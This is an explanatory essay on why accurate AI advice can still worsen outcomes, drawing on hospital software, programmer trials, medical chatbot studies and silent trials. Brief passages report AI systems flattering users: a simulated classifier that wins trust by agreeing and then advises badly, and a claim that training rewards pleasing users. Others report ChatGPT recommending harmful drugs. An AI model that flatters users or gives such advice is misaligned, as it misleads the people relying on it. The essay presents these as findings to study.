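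The treatment also has to be well defined, because "more intensive care" may mean different things in different hospitals. Some patients who start without a treatment begin it later, and the model must allow for that. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does so for statins and blood pressure drugs. The paper acknowledges that its forecasts are only as accurate as the treatment effect estimates they use.

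For a model already in use, one option Liley, Emerson and colleagues discuss is a *hold-out set*, a group of patients whose scores doctors never see. The model doesn't influence these patients' outcomes, so developers can retrain on them without the feedback described above. But if the warnings work, these patients miss the benefit. Neither a hold-out set for retraining nor a forecast for each treatment shows how doctors will respond to what they see. Finding that out takes a randomised rollout that measures patients' outcomes.

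## When the advice changes how work is organised

Organisations usually make other changes when they install new software. They may add steps between a decision and its execution, or have people check the software's output instead of doing the work themselves. They may also cut staff or drop a second check because the software is there, or deal with cases in a different order. The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt depends on none of these changes happening.

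### Extra steps before treatment

The best-known example, which involves no AI, comes from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In October 2002, the hospital replaced handwritten orders for drugs and tests with *computerised physician order entry*, software in which doctors enter each order themselves. The hospital wanted fewer medication errors, and an earlier study there had found significantly less harm from drugs after the change, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006).

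But the death rate rose among children transferred to Pittsburgh from other hospitals. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) reported in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order* that 39 of 1,394 such children (2.8%) died in the 13 months before the change, and 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months after it. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After adjustment for other factors linked to death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

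The computerized order system made doctors slower, though it didn't give them bad advice. It accepted orders only after a child had arrived and registered, so staff could no longer enter them while the child was on the way. An order that had taken seconds to write by hand now took several minutes, according to Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*. Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's authors, said in an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order for a child in intensive care took 10 to 20 clicks. A nurse then had to activate the order and a pharmacist had to process it, and the system was locked during processing, so the doctor couldn't add anything. Before the change, a nurse could take the drug from a dispensing machine near the bed.

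Checks like these suit an ordinary ward. If they prevent one fatal drug error per 1,000 patients, they are well worth a short delay for people who can wait. But if the same delay raises the risk of death by half a percentage point for children in shock, the checks would cause five deaths per 1,000 children while preventing one.

Han and colleagues acknowledged that their before-and-after design couldn't establish cause and effect. The five months with the software ran from autumn to early spring, when children may have been sicker, though there were still more deaths than in the same months a year earlier, according to The Hospitalist. The hospital also introduced the system everywhere within six days, so the study mostly covers a period when staff were getting used to it.

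It's also unclear how much the software was to blame. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) point out in a letter about the study, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized*, that the hospital made several other changes at the same time. It gave staff new roles, put more distance between doctors and nurses while doctors were writing orders, and moved drugs to a central pharmacy. A hospital could install the same software and still keep emergency drugs by the bed.

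### The same supplier, different results

Two other children's hospitals bought ordering software from the same company, Cerner, and did not see more deaths. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reports that in Seattle, the death rate in intensive care fell from 4.22% in the 13 months before the software to 3.46% in the 13 months after. Among children transferred from elsewhere, the group that had done badly in Pittsburgh, the rate fell from 9.6% to 6.3%. Neither fall was statistically significant, and only 284 of the children were transfers, but there was no sign of a rise even in the first five months. Del Beccaro and colleagues credit careful design and support.

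A study of more than 97,000 patient discharges from Stanford's children's hospital found that the adjusted death rate fell by 20% after the hospital introduced the software. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality Associated With Physician* (2010) cautions that other efforts to improve care may have contributed to the drop.

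In *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry (CPOE) and clinical decision support*, Prgomet, Li and colleagues pooled studies of this kind from intensive care units. Prescribing errors fell by 85% after the switch from paper, and deaths in intensive care were somewhat lower (relative risk 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.99). But the figure for deaths excludes the Pittsburgh study, which counted deaths over the whole hospital stay. The four studies that counted deaths this way, including Pittsburgh, give a relative risk of 1.17, with a confidence interval (0.53 to 2.54) wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Nearly all the studies were before-and-after comparisons, and Prgomet and colleagues rated none of them as strong.

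So ordering software doesn't generally seem to cause patient deaths, but its introduction in Pittsburgh may have. The Pittsburgh study bears on AI only by analogy, and it doesn't show how often AI advice will cause similar delays. An AI that recommends the right drug could still delay it if the recommendation needs a similar chain of confirmations, as the forced drug-interaction alert in Philadelphia delayed treatment for a few patients.

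### Checking instead of doing

AI can also slow people down by giving them something to check. Say a task takes m minutes by hand. With an AI, the person spends p minutes on instructions and waiting, then c minutes checking the result. The result is usable with probability q, and otherwise the person does the task by hand after all. The AI saves time on average only if

**p + c < q × m**

For a one-hour task with 10 minutes of instructions and 15 minutes of checking, the AI has to be right more than 42% of the time to save time. Even a very accurate AI can take longer than doing the task by hand if its rare errors are hard to find. If it is right 95% of the time but a proper check takes 50 minutes, the average task takes 63 minutes (10 + 50 + 5% of 60). The person could save time by skipping the check, but would then miss the errors.

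Experts are more likely to lose time this way, because they can do the task quickly themselves. In early 2025, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had known for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that this result stunned experts.

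Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so this was not a case of accurate advice. Their mistaken belief that the AI made them faster matters for accurate systems too, because a company that relies on its staff's estimates could keep a tool that slows them down, or set deadlines around time savings that don't exist.

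The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less. METR considered both figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks that they might have had to do by hand. The tools evidently improved, but the inequality above still applies. As AI takes on longer tasks, m grows, and whether people save time depends increasingly on how hard the results are to check.

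### Twice as many diagnoses, right and wrong

Sometimes AI saves time without improving decisions. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 82 doctors in Germany and Norway three difficult cases of rheumatic disease, taken from published case reports. Half the doctors could use Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, and the rest used their normal resources. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), doctors with the AI took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others, but the two groups' leading diagnoses were right about equally often (33.3% with the AI and 35.0% without).

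Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among doctors who consulted the AI, and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who used ordinary resources. The AI by itself was right only 33.3% of the time, so these doctors, too, were not receiving accurate advice.

Whether the saved time is good for patients depends on what the hospital does with it. In an hour of such cases, a doctor with the AI would get through 38 and a doctor without it 17. That means about 13 right diagnoses instead of 6, and about 25 wrong ones instead of 11. If the additional patients would otherwise have waited months to see anyone, this may be a good bargain. It's a bad one if they would have gone to a specialist who got the answer right, or if a confident wrong diagnosis stops anyone from looking further. The second possibility is a real concern,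 because doctors using the AI gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 57%. (Doctors without it were overconfident too.)

A hospital could instead let its doctors spend the two minutes on the patient. The trial couldn't test either choice, since its doctors had no other patients waiting. AI also doesn't always save time. In a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students were more accurate with a language model than with conventional resources, but took 505 seconds per case instead of 287.

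### Taking away the second check

Once an AI performs well, managers may decide they no longer need the person who did the same job. This can backfire even when the AI is better at that job, because people often catch problems outside their job description.

Imagine a hospital whose doctors make 1,000 prescribing errors a year. Of these, 800 are wrong doses and 200 are other mistakes, such as a drug meant for a different patient. A pharmacist catches 80% of both kinds. An AI catches 95% of the wrong doses, but its developers didn't design it to look for anything else. If the pharmacist and the AI miss errors independently, this many reach patients:

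| Who checks | Wrong doses | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Pharmacist and AI | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| AI | 40 | 200 | 240 |

In a trial that added the AI and kept the pharmacist, errors would fall from 200 to 48. If the hospital then used that result to justify removing the pharmacist, errors would rise to 240, more than before it bought the AI. The trial would have been sound, but it would have tested a different arrangement from the one the hospital adopted.

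Removing a check can also work well. The Swedish mammography trial tested AI and reduced staffing together. Radiologists found more cancers with the AI, even though most mammograms had one reader instead of two.

An AI can replace a check only if people keep using it. For four weeks, doctors at a busy emergency department had access to SHAKED, a decision-support tool built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, a summary of a paper in *Nature Medicine*). The odds that a doctor would open the tool also dropped by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 17% chance six hours later.

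Yesil blames fatigue, but the figures don't establish that. Emergency departments may be busier later in a shift, and doctors finishing up with patients may have fewer new questions. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have been choosing where it was worth the effort. The fall from week to week could just be the novelty wearing off.

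The tool did no detectable harm. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours both in the unit that had it and in a parallel unit that didn't, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. It would become dangerous if a hospital cut back on senior doctors' reviews because the tool was accurate. Many patients seen late in a shift, when doctors may be most likely to make mistakes, would then get neither the review nor the AI.

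### Who waits longer

AI often sets the order in which people deal with cases. Unless it also makes the work faster, moving a case up the queue makes others wait longer.

Suppose a radiologist arrives to find 100 scans from the night before, ten of them urgent, and reads one every six minutes. In random order, the average scan waits about five hours. If an AI flags 20 scans, including nine of the urgent ones, and the radiologist reads those first, the flagged scans wait about one hour on average and the other 80 wait about six. On average, nine urgent patients get their results about four hours sooner, but the tenth, whose scan the AI missed, waits about an hour longer.

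That is usually a good trade, but it depends on the AI ranking scans by how much harm waiting would do. An AI that ranks them by likelihood of disease could put a definite slow-growing tumour ahead of a possible brain bleed. The patient with the bleed would then wait longer than before, even if all the AI's classifications were correct.

The average wait over all 100 scans stays at about five hours whatever the order, so a hospital that tracked only this figure would see neither the benefit nor the harm. To see the harm, it would have to record how long urgent patients wait when the AI fails to flag them. The problem gets worse when scans arrive all day, because each newly flagged scan goes ahead of the unflagged ones already waiting. A limit on how long any scan can wait would protect those patients, but some flagged scans would then wait longer.

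### When the bottleneck moves

Faster or better detection achieves little if nobody has time for the next step. At Duke University's hospital, a model listed patients likely to be readmitted soon after going home, and staff discussed the list with case managers. They could do something for only about a quarter of the flagged patients, according to Amusa and colleagues, because they lacked resources and a clear course of action for the rest. If a hospital can help 50 patients a month and already has a list of 200, a model that finds 100 more doesn't help anyone, but one that better identifies the 50 who would benefit most could still help a great deal.

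Something similar may be happening in science. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

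A longer backlog can help a laboratory whose scientists can tell which hypotheses are promising. If they test ten a month, they will probably do better choosing them from 100 than from 20. If they can't tell which are promising, or if sorting through the 100 takes up time they used to spend on experiments, they may learn less than before, even when the AI's suggestions are as good as their own. The survey collected scientists' impressions and didn't measure what they discovered, so it doesn't show whether longer backlogs helped or hurt.

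## Whether the same effects arise with general-purpose AI assistants

Most of the systems discussed so far do one job, such as scoring defendants or marking polyps. Many people now get advice from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on *large language models*, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text.

An assistant differs from a risk score in four relevant ways. A court's software calculates a score from records it already has, while an assistant's user must ask a question and supply the facts. The assistant answers in fluent, often persuasive prose. It covers so many tasks that nobody can learn its error rate on each. Its developer may also replace the underlying model every few months.

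These differences should make some of the six premises safer and others shakier:

| Premise | With an assistant, its failure should | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People weigh the advice correctly | Persist | Measured in trials with doctors |
| Effort and skill stay as they were | Grow | Lost learning measured in a school; spread to other tasks inferred |
| Reading the advice costs nothing | Weaken when people ask for advice, grow when it arrives unasked | Mostly inferred |
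| More accurate answers mean better outcomes | Persist | Bad drug advice after correct diagnoses measured; effect on health inferred |
| The prediction stays true when people act on it | Weaken for questions of fact, persist for forecasts | Inferred |
| The rest of the work stays the same | Grow | Inferred |

### Facts that never reach the model

Users must supply the facts, so the advice they get may be much worse than the model's test scores suggest, and this problem comes before all six premises.

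In a randomised trial, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were leading models in late 2024. The others used whatever method they liked, usually a search engine.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named the right condition 95% of the time. People who consulted them did so less than 35% of the time, while people who used search tools did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. On this task, the assistants made people less accurate than an ordinary search did, and left them about 60 points below the models alone. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right about 56% of the time and their users about 44%. The University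 of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models' users made no better decisions than the comparison group.

Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

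Users also overlooked correct diagnoses, or couldn't tell them from the wrong ones in the same answer. A few moderate losses like these are enough to explain a large fall. Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 60% of the time. The model then names the right condition in 95% of those conversations and 30% of the others, and the user picks it out of the answer half the time. The share of users who end up right is

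**(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 0.5 = 34.5%**

These inputs are invented to match the trial's result, but they show where improvement would help. A model that never erred when it had the decisive symptom would raise the result only to 36%. If users mentioned that symptom 95% of the time, the result would reach 46%. If they recognised the right condition 80% of the time, the result would reach 55%.

Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors who had read the referral letter and questioned the patient made a diagnosis that matched the final one in 66 cases. A model tested on a finished case description doesn't have to draw out the facts this way.

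Models could ask more questions themselves. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models already have the knowledge to ask the right questions, but that their training rewards continuing a text and pleasing the user more than noticing what is missing. This explanation is a theory, but *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models assess reports of patient safety incidents, provides some evidence of the weakness itself. Some leading open models gave verdicts nearly as accurate as those of mid-range commercial models, but scored as low as 36.5% at detecting missing information.

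How users describe themselves also changes the answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, worded as if from a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, and in 66% of answers to clinicians. This difference may be sensible, since clinicians are already professionals, but it means that a test with questions worded as if from a clinician doesn't measure the advice patients get.

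### Doctors who had the right answer on screen

Doctors know which facts matter, so they should lose less information when they talk to an AI assistant. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

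The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The trial is now outdated as a guide to what models can do, but its shortfall still needs explaining. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4, while 29 of the 50 doctors used language models less than once a month or had never used them regularly. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

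The result also didn't hold for every task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial at the same universities, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a response to the first trial, Everett and colleagues customised GPT-4 to work through a diagnosis with the doctor. Doctors scored 85% and 82% with two versions of this setup, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

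Those last figures come from Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, who ran their own trial with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants in the AI group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had prepared in advance, and could change their answer. This removed any difficulty with asking questions:

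| | Right diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group, after the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

AI clearly helped here, by 20 points compared with the group that had none. But when a doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of 178 cases. This is automation neglect, and better questions couldn't have prevented it. The opposite error was rare: after a wrong suggestion, doctors spoiled only one of 69 answers that had started out right. (That is weaker evidence of good judgment if most of the 69 came with a right suggestion, which couldn't have misled anyone.)

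Oddly, the second row of the table shows that doctors in the AI group did 12 points worse than doctors in the other group before seeing any advice. They may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming, which is the kind of effect the recruiter experiment looked for. Chance or a difference between the groups could also explain the gap. Comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestion would therefore put the benefit at 32 points instead of 20.

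In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The suggestions probably helped, but the study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each case a second time.

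Not every group neglects good advice this much. In the trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Teams gave their own answer, saw two AI answers and then made a final choice. Overall, they outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. They missed a right AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%.

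The exception was when one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer. Teams then failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. An assistant could make this worse, because users often include their own theory in the question. A doctor who writes "I suspect pneumonia" and gets back "pneumonia is likely" may treat the reply as independent evidence, even though it rests partly on the doctor's own message. The tournament didn't test this, so it is an inference.

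### How the answer is written

An AI assistant can give reasons for its advice, whereas a risk score gives its user little to judge it by. Those reasons should help people find mistakes, but fluent reasons can also make a mistake more convincing.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated models' answers to medical questions. The doctors rated the better models higher than the worse ones, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence, but it fits the Oxford participants' trouble telling good suggestions from bad.

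Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested the form of the answer directly. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three forms. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases:

| Form of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
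|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right. Radiologists who saw a list of alternatives followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more than twice as often as the other radiologists did, even though such a list seems like a good way to keep a doctor's mind open.

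It's less clear that the step-by-step form helped people reason, because it also produced more right answers from GPT-4. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every form, the reasoning gave no significant advantage, though this left out the cases where the advice made the most difference. The figures in the last column are also hard to compare, because the groups didn't face the same errors. GPT-4 was wrong on five, seven and four of the 20 cases respectively, and some errors are more tempting than others.

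Evidence that a reader can check may help more than an argument. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that handle unpaid debts. In a *default judgment*, the court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Someone must still check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements, and in Los Angeles staff have about four minutes per case. The court rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

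The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, recommends an answer on each requirement and highlights the passage in the creditor's papers that supports it. In a test, 66 law students stood in for court clerks. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On six of the seven requirements, they scored slightly higher than the assistant alone, though those differences weren't statistically significant.

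The largest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Finding a date in 55 pages takes a while, but checking a highlighted date takes seconds. In the earlier time-saving formula, the time spent checking was therefore small compared with the time needed to do the work. A doctor who wants to verify a diagnosis has no highlighted passage to check it against.

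Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they still followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students got right. Aided students rejected nine of 11 cases that should have failed outright, and unaided students rejected eight, but there were too few of these cases to show whether aided students caught the worst defects more often. Students had up to ten minutes per case, so the result may not carry over to clerks who have only four.

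### Effort, attention and consequences

A general-purpose assistant that drafts letters, suggests diagnoses and checks doses could weaken a doctor's skill at all three, whereas an AI for colonoscopy can weaken only the skills used in colonoscopy. The Turkish school trial measured such a loss in mathematics and showed that hints could avoid it. Whether the loss spreads across a working life is still a guess. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine cases will leave doctors with only the hardest ones and let their expertise decay, but they do not measure this decay.

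Attention should be less of a problem when people choose when to ask for advice, because the assistant doesn't interrupt them. Answers do take time to read (GPT-4's step-by-step explanations for the radiologists averaged 189 words, three times the length of its short ones), but neither Goh's trial nor the nephrology trial found a clear difference in time per case. The advantage disappears when assistants send people unrequested findings, as curl's maintainers discovered.

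An AI assistant can diagnose a disease correctly and still recommend bad treatment. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a study by Si and colleagues in which researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful drugs in 23 of 27 trials, and its diagnosis was correct in 16 of those 23. A benchmark that scored only the diagnoses would have counted those 16 as successes. The harm to real patients depends on what they would have done without ChatGPT, since a busy pharmacist might have sold them the same drugs.

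Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another language model rate the risk of each conversation, and it rated about one in five as high-risk. When they also gave it what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, it changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because exercise that suits a healthy adult can injure someone who has just had surgery. The study rated possible harm and had no record of what happened to the users.

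Self-fulfilling predictions should matter less when people ask about fixed facts, such as which drugs interact, than when they ask for forecasts. If someone asks whether a struggling shop will survive, reads that it probably won't and stops investing in it, that decision may cause the shop to fail.

The effect on how work is organised should grow with general-purpose assistants, because an employer can use one assistant to change many jobs at once and may remove several informal checks in the process. Slower work may be becoming less of a problem, since the programmers in METR's studies at first lost time with AI but later probably saved it.

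### Would a much better AI solve the problem?

If the AI is good enough, people can accept all its answers. As in the scan example, review improves on the AI alone only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they change from right to wrong. If a person corrects half the errors of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, they can change up to 12.5% of its right answers before review does net harm. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. As the AI improves, accepting everything gets closer to the best policy, and the overlap model gives the same result. Doctors in the nephrology trial would have done far better by adopting every suggestion from GPT-5.

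More accurate AI can also make up for careless review. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and people catch 60% of its errors, 2% of cases go wrong. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, at most 1% of cases go wrong, even if nobody checks its answers.

So less human involvement isn't necessarily a failure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, had language models share a maze game with a person, where either could reach the target. Three of the four models could solve the mazes almost perfectly alone. They nearly always moved by themselves when the person had no shorter route, and brought in the person on about 80% of first moves when the person did. (The four human players were all among the paper's authors, so this is a demonstration more than a survey of how such teams work.)

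All this assumes that the AI's remaining errors are no worse than the ones it stopped making. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

A person is often still responsible for finding such errors, because a judge must sign the ruling or a doctor must answer for the treatment. Suppose a clerk reviews ten cases a day from an AI that is wrong once in 500. The clerk will meet an error about once every ten weeks, and so will get almost no practice at recognising them. As the AI becomes more accurate, the clerk's review adds less, but the clerk still takes the blame for errors. Somebody still has to decide whether the person is there to improve the decision or only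 to be accountable for it, however accurate the AI becomes.

A better model helps only if it is better at the part of the interaction that fails. The Oxford models already recognised 95% of the conditions from a full description, so more medical knowledge would have helped little, while asking the right questions might have helped a lot. In the donated conversations, the share rated high-risk rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in two of them with GPT-5.2. This doesn't prove that the advice got worse, because newer models may refuse fewer questions, or people may trust them with harder ones. But the improvement in models' test scores over those years didn't show up as safer conversations.

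### When a better model makes a worse team

People who work with an AI for long enough learn where it fails. The trivia teams gave wrong final answers 28% of the time in early rounds and 18% in later ones. An update can make some of that knowledge obsolete, so a more accurate model can lower the team's performance, as *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 800 of adults and 200 of children. Her AI is right on every adult and on half the children. She has learned to accept its answers for adults and to read the children's scans herself, which she gets right 80% of the time. Now the developer releases one of two updates, both more accurate than the old model:

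| | AI alone | Team, if she keeps her habit |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 | 960 |
| Update with 90 fewer errors on children and 50 new ones on adults | 940 | 910 |
| Update with 40 fewer errors on children and no new ones | 940 | 960 |

After the first update, the team gets 50 fewer answers right because the model's new errors are in cases she no longer checks. She still does better than the 800 she would get right alone, so this isn't harm in the sense used here, but her patients were better off before the update. If she learned to accept the new model's answers for children too, the team would get 940 right, still below 960.

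Bansal and colleagues found that, on three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining doesn't prevent a new model from failing on cases the old one got right. They proposed a training method that penalizes these failures. Developers can raise the penalty to preserve users' habits or lower it to gain accuracy.

The experiments used narrow classifiers. The problem is probably worse with general-purpose assistants, because an update can change a model's behavior on thousands of tasks at once and no user will retest them all. As models improve, however, a larger share of users may do well just by accepting the answer, and an update would disrupt fewer of their habits.

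Accuracy and usefulness can come apart even without an update. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, trained several image classifiers to tell apart dog breeds and everyday objects, then simulated people using their advice. The simulated people kept their own answer when confident. When unsure, they followed the AI more often if it tended to agree with them on the cases they felt confident about. Without AI, they were right 65.1% of the time:

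| AI trained to | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Be as accurate as possible | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Make the team as accurate as possible | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Switch between the two specialists in the rows above | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The second AI is about five points less accurate than the first, but its team does nearly two points better because its accuracy is concentrated in the cases where people will use its advice. The fourth AI makes the team do worse than people alone, because it gains their trust by agreeing with them and then gives them poor advice when they need it. An assistant that flatters its users might have the same effect, though the simulation didn't include one.

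The last row is the paper's main result. Each specialist is weak alone, but the combination is the most accurate AI in the table, so the result doesn't show that weaker AI makes better teams. The combination also has the largest shortfall, since the simulated people would have gained another 7.5 points by accepting all its answers. Real people might respond differently, because the simulation assumed a rule for when people trust the AI.

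## Forecasting the effect before anyone sees the advice

A hospital can test an AI system before it affects any decisions by running a *silent trial* (or "shadow trial"), in which the system runs on live cases but the people making the decisions can't see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on how AI performs as a major gap, and a silent trial provides some of that evidence. Finding out how people react to the advice takes a separate experiment with volunteers.

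### Running a silent trial

No formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare exists, according to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and others that *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites. A trial meant to forecast how a team will perform needs at least these steps:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a true case, how long to wait for the outcome, and at what score the AI would raise an alert.
2. Run the AI at the moment when it would run in real use, and store each output, with its time, where staff can't see it.
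3. Record each person's own judgment and its time, preferably as a probability.
4. Record the outcome, and keep the AI's output from whoever judges it.
5. Compare both sets of judgments with the outcomes, month by month as well as overall.

People's own judgments are the hardest information to get. Ordinary records contain decisions without the probability estimates behind them. A doctor who orders a scan, for example, may think cancer unlikely but worth ruling out. Asking doctors for a quick probability on a sample of cases provides the missing estimates, but takes some of their time.

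A small difference in timing can make the comparison unfair. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* compared a model with nurses and doctors, but the clinicians had up to two hours more data and could put off answering about difficult patients. *DEPLOYR* describes more exact timing, with 12 models predicting laboratory results at the moment a clinician signed the order for the test.

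*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images set aside from the development data, its AUC was 0.90. The hospital then ran it silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The AI had flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%, and a hospital that counted only missed cases would not have noticed the problem.

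The developers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the development data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, a second silent trial on 711 kidneys gave an AUC of 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. At those rates, the AI would have flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and about 293 of the others, so only about one in five flagged kidneys would have been obstructed.

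The trial counted an obstruction as real if the child eventually had an operation. This made the hospital's own decision the standard of truth, so the trial didn't test whether the AI's advice contained information the surgeons lacked.

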